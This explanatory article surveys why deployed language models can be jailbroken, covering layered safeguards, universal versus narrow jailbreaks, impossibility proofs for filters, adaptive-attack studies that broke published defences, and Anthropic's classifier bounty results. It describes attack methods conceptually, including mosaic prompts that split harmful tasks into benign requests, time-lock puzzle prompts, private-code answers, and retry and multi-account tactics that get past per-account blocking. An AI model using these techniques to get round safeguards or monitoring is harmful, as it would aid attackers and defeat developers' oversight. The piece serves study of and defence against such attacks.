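# Why every deployed language model can be jailbroken, and whether release should stop because of it

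## What a jailbreak is and when it counts as universal

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks such as writing and running software. The training that lets a model explain how vaccines are made or find a flaw in a bank's code also gives it knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or rob the bank. The companies that sell access to the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the model, applies the term to cleverly worded questions, and also to custom software that operates the model and to arrangements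 of several models working together.

Jailbreaks became a political matter in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic described the cause as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to a quotation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Whether a jailbreak is universal matters a great deal.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the people at risk are usually third parties. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. The worker has asked for nothing harmful and is the victim. The two attacks need different remedies. Checking who the users are may keep jailbreakers out, but it doesn't protect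 an honest user whose inbox contains a planted message.

### The layers around a deployed model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer rewards the model for refusing and penalises it for complying, until it is more likely to refuse than to comply. But the dangerous knowledge usually stays in the model, and an unusual prompt can still bring it out.

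The next layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the design Anthropic has since built on. One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and, after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. On jailbreak attempts held back from training, adding classifiers raised the model's refusal rate from 14% to over 95%.

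Fable 5 has a two-stage version for cybersecurity. A probe, a simple detector attached to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), screens all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. If it blocks something, an older, less capable Claude model answers the user on most interfaces.

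An attacker can spread a project over many sessions and several accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. Only someone who can compare stored conversations will see the pattern, and Anthropic gives this reason in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* for keeping data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the retention hard to accept. Anthropic then let eligible customers use the model with no retention until it could offer a system that stores the data on the customer's side. In the meantime, this way of detecting misuse was largely missing for those customers.

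The outermost layer limits who has access. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, was for a small number of vetted partners who defend critical software. A developer can restrict access this way only while it runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, gets the refusal training but can run the model without the other layers.

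Engineers use the term defence in depth for a set of imperfect safeguards that an attacker must get past together. It works best when the safeguards fail on different requests, because a classifier adds little protection if the prompts that get past the model also get past the classifier.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer must choose the threshold at which blocking begins. In a hypothetical case, 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 and blocks one harmless request in a thousand, or about 1,000 in all. These wrongly blocked requests are called false positives. With a lower threshold, it catches 99 but blocks one harmless request in a hundred, or about 10,000. The lower threshold catches nine more harmful requests but adds about 9,000 false positives. Because harmful requests are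 rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more wrong blocks than right ones.

A better classifier reduces the trade-off between refusing legitimate users and helping malicious ones, but it can't eliminate it, because so much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems, counts as high-risk dual use. Whether such an attack is a job or a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the prompt may not include either fact. Even a classifier that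 interpreted every word correctly would therefore have to turn away some professionals or help some criminals.

For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to turn professionals away. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, which is a band of probably harmless requests that the developer deliberately sets the classifier to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this band much wider than in any earlier launch. The margin is also a buffer against jailbreaks, because an attacker who shifts the classifier's boundary a little gains only the requests inside the band, which are probably harmless.

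At launch, the safety margin in biology covered almost the whole subject, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. By August, researchers had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful requests missed, and said only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders can therefore see how the change helped users, but not whether, or by how much, it reduced safety.

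### Universal and non-universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. A non-universal jailbreak, which some sources call narrow or task-specific, unblocks only a few specific behaviours. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more exactly as one that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. The attacker then has, in effect, a model without safeguards for that domain. A universal jailbreak need not work on every subject or on every company's model.

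Testers have to choose a number for "the vast majority". When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a prototype, they set ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it answered all ten. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead required an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This threshold separates a technique that works on 74% of requests from one that works on 76%, although the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

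Using that cutoff, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading models. They found 63 universal ones for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500, assembled with expert guidance, included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and again none for the other two. The gap between the models is too large to be explained by the choice of cutoff. The zeros are less conclusive because the study left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. Results also varied by domain. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did the same or worse in the other four domains.

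Universality is a matter of degree, and many real jailbreaks fall between a trick that works for one task and one that removes all of a model's safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it so that it sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, but it did not reliably work for a whole one.

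At the lower end, Anthropic separates "minor" jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin or into ambiguous requests just beyond it, from narrow ones that unblock something clearly harmful. The distinction is reasonable, but because the developer sets the margin, it also has a large say in which bypasses count as minor. People can also dispute whether something is a jailbreak at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed one within days of the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

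### Why breadth matters: a project with ten steps

The main concern about jailbreaks is uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model that they couldn't do with other available tools. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gets significant uplift in a field such as chemical weapons only if the model helps at nearly every stage, in detail, and reliably enough that the user doesn't need to check the answers.

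Suppose a harmful project needs ten answers that the safeguards should block, and fails if any one is missing. If a jailbreak gets each answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all ten with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 0.1% for a jailbreak that works 50% of the time on each answer, and about 60% for one that works 95% of the time. The second jailbreak is less than twice as reliable on any single answer, but roughly 600 times as likely to get all ten.

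If the attacker can try each step up to five times and keep the first good answer, the chance of passing one step becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. For *p* = 50%, that is about 97%, and the chance of passing all ten steps rises to about 73%.

| Chance of success per try | All ten steps, one try each | All ten steps, up to five tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 73% |
| 75% | 6% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |

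An attacker who can recognise a good answer can therefore make up for most of a jailbreak's unreliability by retrying. Someone writing an attack on a computer system can often run the code to see whether it works. But a novice following instructions for a toxin may be unable to tell a correct step from a plausible wrong one, so the middle column applies to them.

Assuming independence can also overestimate or underestimate the chance of finishing the project. A technique might work every time on half the steps and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 50%, but the project fails regardless of the number of retries. Or all ten steps might succeed or fail together, depending on whether the developer has fixed the flaw that the technique exploits. The chance of finishing is then 50% even with a single try at each step.

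However, retries can expose an attacker if the developer records every failed try as a block. At 50% per try, an attacker who completes all ten steps will have made about 18 requests on average, 8 of them blocked. If the developer closes the account at the third block, the chance of finishing drops from 73% to about 2%. Under the same rule, an attacker whose technique works 95% of the time still finishes in about 98% of cases. This sort of monitoring can make a non-universal jailbreak nearly useless for a long project, but it does little against a universal one. That is the best practical reason for singling out universal jailbreaks, even though the cutoff for calling a jailbreak universal is arbitrary.

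The three-block rule is too simple. An attacker can open new accounts, so the developer needs to compare conversations across accounts. A wide safety margin blocks innocent people, and a security engineer could reach three blocks in a morning of legitimate work. Breadth also matters less when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, such as one revealing an unknown flaw in widely used software, so Anthropic's proposed severity scale treats breadth as only one of four factors.

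Anthropic calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model. It said it expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, also says the company does not expect perfect robustness. This raises the questions of whether any safeguard can be complete and, if none can, what that means for the decision to release a model.

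## Proofs and experiments showing that no safeguard is complete

Since 2023, theorists have proved that several broad types of safeguard must either let some harmful requests through or block some harmless ones. Experimenters have also broken most of the published defences they seriously tried to break. The proofs apply however good the engineering is, as long as their assumptions hold, but they give little idea of how difficult an attack would be. The experiments show this difficulty only for the defences that researchers chose to attack.

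### Training that makes harm rare

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely, but seldom impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that an attacker can exploit whatever probability remains. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where α is the probability that unprompted text comes from the ill-behaved one. A prompt changes this probability, because a language model tends to continue a text the way it began. Each sentence that is more typical of the ill-behaved component than of the well-behaved one makes the model more likely to continue in the same way.

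Suppose a harmful tendency starts with a weight of 0.001, so its odds are 1 to 999, and each sentence the attacker adds doubles those odds. After ten sentences the odds are 1,024 to 999, or about even. If the developer trains the model until the tendency is a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences, because ten doublings multiply the odds by about a thousand.

| Sentences in the prompt | Tendency starts at 1 in 1,000 | Tendency starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
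|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The theorem's formula has the same form. Let β measure how strongly each sentence favours the ill-behaved component, on a logarithmic scale, and let ε be the shortfall from that component's full bad behaviour that the attacker will accept. Then a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is long enough. In the doubling example, β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives about 15 sentences. The weight α enters only through its logarithm, so making a behaviour much rarer adds only a few sentences to this length.

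Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for some common additions to training. If the developer puts its own instructions ahead of the user's prompt, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, each refusal strengthens the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more overall. If the system generates many answers and picks the best-behaved, the length of text the attacker needs rises with the logarithm of the number of answers. With the doubling figures, a system that generates a thousand answers for each one it delivers forces the attacker to write ten more sentences.

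Wolf and colleagues also tested this on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, using a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the hidden component. About three sentences made the model disagreeable, and the developer's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimates of α in such tests ran from roughly one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion. Since a few sentences overcame odds that small, a real sentence can do far more than double them. From the same experiments, they conjecture that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

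These tests concerned attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model can pick up a hostile tone without giving accurate instructions for anything. The theorem requires that the ill-behaved component stay bad whatever the prompt, and it doesn't apply to a model from which training has removed the behaviour altogether. A strict limit on prompt length would defeat the attack in theory, as Wolf and colleagues point out, but a model that has to read contracts or whole software projects must accept long prompts.

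### Judging an answer by its meaning

A developer can leave the model unchanged and check its answers instead. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examined safeguards that block an answer because of its meaning. When the answer is a computer program, its meaning is what it does when run. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that sorting programs by any non-trivial feature of their behaviour is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it correctly for all programs.

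No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is harmful. If a perfect checker existed, we could take any program, isolate it so that it can do no damage, and add a harmful step that starts only when the program finishes. The combined program would do harm exactly if the original one finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

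*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a perfect filter can exist. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which answers the policy forbids. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do harm does not. Any filter that stops all harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. Using a second language model as the judge doesn't remove this limit, because that model is also an algorithm.

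Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real models, which have limits on length. These limits make the list of forbidden answers finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. The list may be too long to use in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different answers of 100 words. But the theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter rule that identifies every forbidden answer for a particular system.

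Glukhov and colleagues therefore offer a separate proof for answers of limited length. Suppose the model can write in any code that a user specifies, and only the user knows how to decode the result. Any answer might then be a harmful text in disguise, so a filter that reads only the answer has to pass everything or block everything. The proof assumes that the model follows complicated coding instructions without mistakes. They also acknowledge that the strict result does not hold for a safeguard that examines prompts and answers together, because the prompt may reveal the code.

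### Harmless answers that add up to harm

A more practical attack needs no disguise because it splits a harmful task into permissible requests. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, but each of its functions has ordinary uses. Backup software also encrypts files. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who requests these functions in separate conversations and then assembles them, which they call a mosaic prompt. Even an accurate filter can't block this attack if it judges one conversation at a time, because each answer is permissible.

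Even a model limited to two possible replies could leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests. The leak is possible in theory, but a developer who looked at the account would probably notice it.

The attacker must also know which parts to ask for and how to assemble them, although the model may sometimes supply that plan too. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that is allowed to output the letters of the alphabet. A user could assemble those letters into a forbidden text only if they already knew the text. Mosaic prompts are therefore more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice.

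Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating the problem as one of training better classifiers and should instead use methods from computer security, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time. Anthropic's storage of Fable 5 conversations for 30 days is one such measure.

### A filter weaker than its model

Screening every request has to be fast and use little computing power, so developers usually use classifiers smaller than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power to defeat a filter on prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computing.

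To make such a puzzle, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. The key to the message is the result of squaring a given number over and over, perhaps a billion times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product. The sender, who knows the primes, can compute the key with a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

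In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve it, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. It must therefore either let the harmful prompts through or block harmless ones too.

The result rests on a standard but unproven assumption that nobody can find a shortcut without knowing the primes. A bigger reservation is that Ball and colleagues construct a model that checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds, behaviour they acknowledge is contrived. They prove that some models cannot be protected by any weaker filter, but not that any model on the market is one of them. An ordinary model would need instructions for decoding the puzzle, and a filter might recognise those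 instructions. Ball and colleagues answer that flaws that look artificial tend to turn up in practice, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in 2016. The warning is fair, but one theft doesn't show how often this happens.

Ball and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model itself. This limit matters only where harm is hard to recognise, because, as they note, a filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to identify. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. The theorem applies less well to instructions for making a weapon, since an expert who read them would usually recognise them.

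Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without access to the model's internal workings. The probe on Fable 5 reads the model's activations, so it has some of that access and falls outside these proofs. A prompt filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzles too, but it could take as much compute to run as the model, and somebody would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

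### What the proofs leave open

None of these results measures how difficult it is to attack a real product. Wolf and colleagues give the length of an attack in sentences, but the attacker still has to find the right sentences. The attack that Ball and colleagues describe is easy only against a model built to be vulnerable to it. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the number of possible texts and sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in everyday use. They show that for any policy and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted answers no more often than that rate. However, no general method can find that filter when the policy is undecidable.

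A low error rate in everyday use, however, can still allow large expected losses when attackers choose the requests. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, which is the chance that the use comes from an attacker, times the chance that the attacker succeeds, times the damage. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, who succeeds 1% of the time and then causes $100 million of damage. The filter fails only once in 100 million uses, but the expected loss is still a dollar per use. They recommend that a safety requirement state a tolerable error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce something harmful.

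None of the proofs apply to a model that refuses everything, but such a model is useless, which is why Ball and colleagues require their filters to accept innocent prompts. A wide safety margin moves a model partway toward refusing everything. The theorems show that a developer must accept some errors, either letting harmful prompts through or refusing innocent ones, but the developer can choose which.

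Some of the proofs also cover less than their titles suggest. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They proved that such a program can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Suppose a safe prompt is altered in tiny steps until it becomes unsafe. The program leaves every prompt unchanged up to the boundary, and because it must treat similar prompts similarly, it leaves the prompt on the boundary unchanged too. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory by computer, in about 360 theorems, so the mathematics is secure. But the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that blocks prompts, because the classifier can allow one prompt and block a nearly identical one. The paper expressly excludes such classifiers, along with refusal training and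 filters on the model's answers, and most developers already use these safeguards.

A complete safeguard is possible when the harm is a specific action. For example, a program that intercepts every delete command can perfectly enforce a rule against an AI agent deleting files, regardless of why the agent issued the command. Amer and colleagues prove this for any fixed list of actions, provided the program can observe and stop each of them. This approach works for agents inside a company's own systems, but not for dangerous knowledge, because there the harmful event is the delivery of the text, and the safeguard again depends on judging what the text means.

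In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put filters around a range of current models and increased the computing power the filters could use. For every model and type of filter, harmful answers became less frequent, then levelled off above zero. The evidence is weak because they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can appear in a warning as easily as in an instruction.

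### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In 2023, it seemed that most attacks would be automated. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated search for strings of text that would make a model comply, and the strings often worked on other models too. The search was slow, taking 500 rounds of 512 queries, about 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token string.

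Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote that paper, later led a study of how well defences had held up, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They and their colleagues observed that skilled people routinely outdid automated attacks, yet defence researchers kept testing against those attacks, or against lists of prompts that had worked on older models. A defence could score well by blocking only what its designers already knew about. Computer security has long used a stricter test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it.

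The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences this way. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some plant a hidden signal that a successful attack would disturb. For each defence, the researchers chose an automated attack that generated a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They gave the attacks ample computing power and checked the successes by hand.

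The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. On a standard collection of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks.

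The other ten defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The developers of one, MetaSecAlign, had reported a 2% attack success rate, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. They also compared seven defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, first with a fixed attack from a public benchmark and then with an adaptive one. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the system still completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
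|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the system completed by almost half. MELON and PIGuard both stopped the fixed attack completely, so anyone who had tested them only against that attack would have thought them perfect. Successful attacks on this model typically needed only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

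Results also varied by model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, while the adaptive one succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this. They also found that combining several filters failed to stop their attacks, so defence in depth may fail when all the layers are similar classifiers.

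People did better than the programs. More than 500 participants entered a red-teaming contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 of its prompt injection challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% within its limit of 800 queries. The comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

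Most individual attempts in the contest failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. The study measured whether determined attackers eventually get through, and didn't account for the risk that a company would notice the failed attempts and close the attackers' accounts. Only two of the twelve defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, so the study is better evidence about how researchers test defences than about how hard the leading commercial models are to jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

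The study left out one group of defences because its attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. These systems fix the plan of action before the model reads any outside material, so a planted message can't change what the agent does. They closely resemble the program that intercepts delete commands, and like it, they suit only a limited set of tasks. They also don't protect against jailbreaks, because there the attacker sets the task.

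### Defences published since

Some newer defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly removes parts of a prompt many times and combines the results, so that a few altered words can't decide the outcome. On Llama 3, this reduced the success rate of one class of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee for the same family of methods and reports that its version also withstands adaptive attacks.

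The guarantee that Cheng and colleagues prove covers only prompts within a set number of changes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the whole request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) explains that, with similar guarantees, an attack that doesn't have the assumed form leaves the user with only whatever protection the bare model provides. A proof of robustness is therefore consistent with the proofs that no safeguard is complete, because it applies only to the attacks it defines.

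*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) repeats the pattern that Nasr and colleagues found. JBShield is a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activations. A standard automated attack had reportedly never succeeded against it, but one designed with JBShield in mind succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. The researchers then built a replacement that tracks the activations across several layers of the model, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, including the threshold at which it raised an alarm. This attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a large improvement, but the researchers were attacking their own design, and they acknowledge that attacks written in natural-sounding language remain a challenge.

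## Constitutional Classifiers and the cost of a universal jailbreak

Even if every safeguard can fail, a developer can try to increase the effort needed to break it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to do this against universal jailbreaks. The company has used them since May 2025 to keep its more capable models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's announcement of the safeguards, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company did not design them to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are easy to look up, and it expected people to find new jailbreaks.

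### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that sorts subjects into forbidden and allowed. In a version for chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues forbade help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and allowed explanations of medicines, household products and school chemistry. They also put counterfeiting and computer hacking on the allowed list, because they wanted this classifier to catch only help with chemical weapons, so other safeguards have to deal with other harms.

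Few real requests for help with chemical weapons are available to learn from, so language models write the training examples. The researchers start with a model that has not been trained to refuse. It writes requests for every category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in many wordings. The researchers add ordinary requests that contractors collected and train a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

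The list of allowed subjects was as important as the list of forbidden ones. Training on examples generated from the allowed list improved the classifiers' detection of jailbreaks by more than 40% at the same false positive rate. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry tends to flag all chemistry as harmful. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, which lets more harmful requests through.

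The classifier that reads answers has a harder task because it must judge each answer before the model has finished writing it. Each training example has one label for the whole text, and the classifier learns to predict that label from the text up to each point. The researchers gradually changed the training so that the highest score so far counted as the classifier's verdict, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. In an automated test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped 117 answers only after something harmful had appeared.

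### What the first generation cost

Sharma and colleagues built two main systems and tested them differently. Paid human testers attacked the prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, too much for a commercial product. The later system used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed subjects. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the evidence that it resisted jailbreaks came from automated tests, and the paid testers never attacked it.

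The 0.38-point figure is also not statistically significant, since it amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. And an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often chemists are wrongly blocked. The later system wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers cost more to run but made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was the small classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

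### The bounty and the public challenge

To test the prototype, Anthropic picked 405 people from about 800 applicants and invited them to attack it through HackerOne, a bug-bounty company. About 183 actively took part over two months. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by checking it for details that an unguarded model would have given. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and the testers' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

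No technique got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports got answers to more than six at half the detail, but none got more than five in full detail, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports. Some high scores came from weaknesses in the grading, which gave points for long answers with the right keywords even when they were of little practical use. One report seemed to get answers to all ten, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

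Sharma and colleagues used these results to estimate how much the classifiers would reduce an attacker's chance of finishing a long project. They assumed that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, which gives an average chance of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 77%, per step. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% with an unguarded model to about 7%. Over fifty steps, they calculated a reduction of about 100,000-fold. They rightly offer this only as an illustration, because most of the reduction comes from the choice of fifty steps and the calculation leaves out retries.

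In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. By its count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

One of the four winners, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another winner's technique borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the technique for some other questions. It judged that the other two winners had not used a universal technique. Two days into the contest, the company had announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners $55,000.

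All four obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, which is what a real attacker would care about. As the contest began, Willison had complained that Anthropic's earlier bounty sought only a universal jailbreak, when a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. He had a point, because a patient attacker with several narrow techniques may get just as far. A universal jailbreak is still more dangerous, because the finder can pass it to a novice, who can then use it on new questions.

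### The second generation

Further testing exposed a weakness in the original design, which used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. An answer could pass if it looked harmful only to someone who had also read the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about answers in a private code relies on the same gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt, then checks the answer against it a batch of tokens at a time.

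Attacks on the old design often made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The extra errors make a jailbreak less useful to an attacker, and a novice would have trouble spotting them. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that someone could find a third that harms performance less.

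The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. The researchers cut the cost by putting a smaller classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on about a tenth. The smaller classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, as on Fable 5. The probe uses activations that the model already computes to answer. At each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds the results. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

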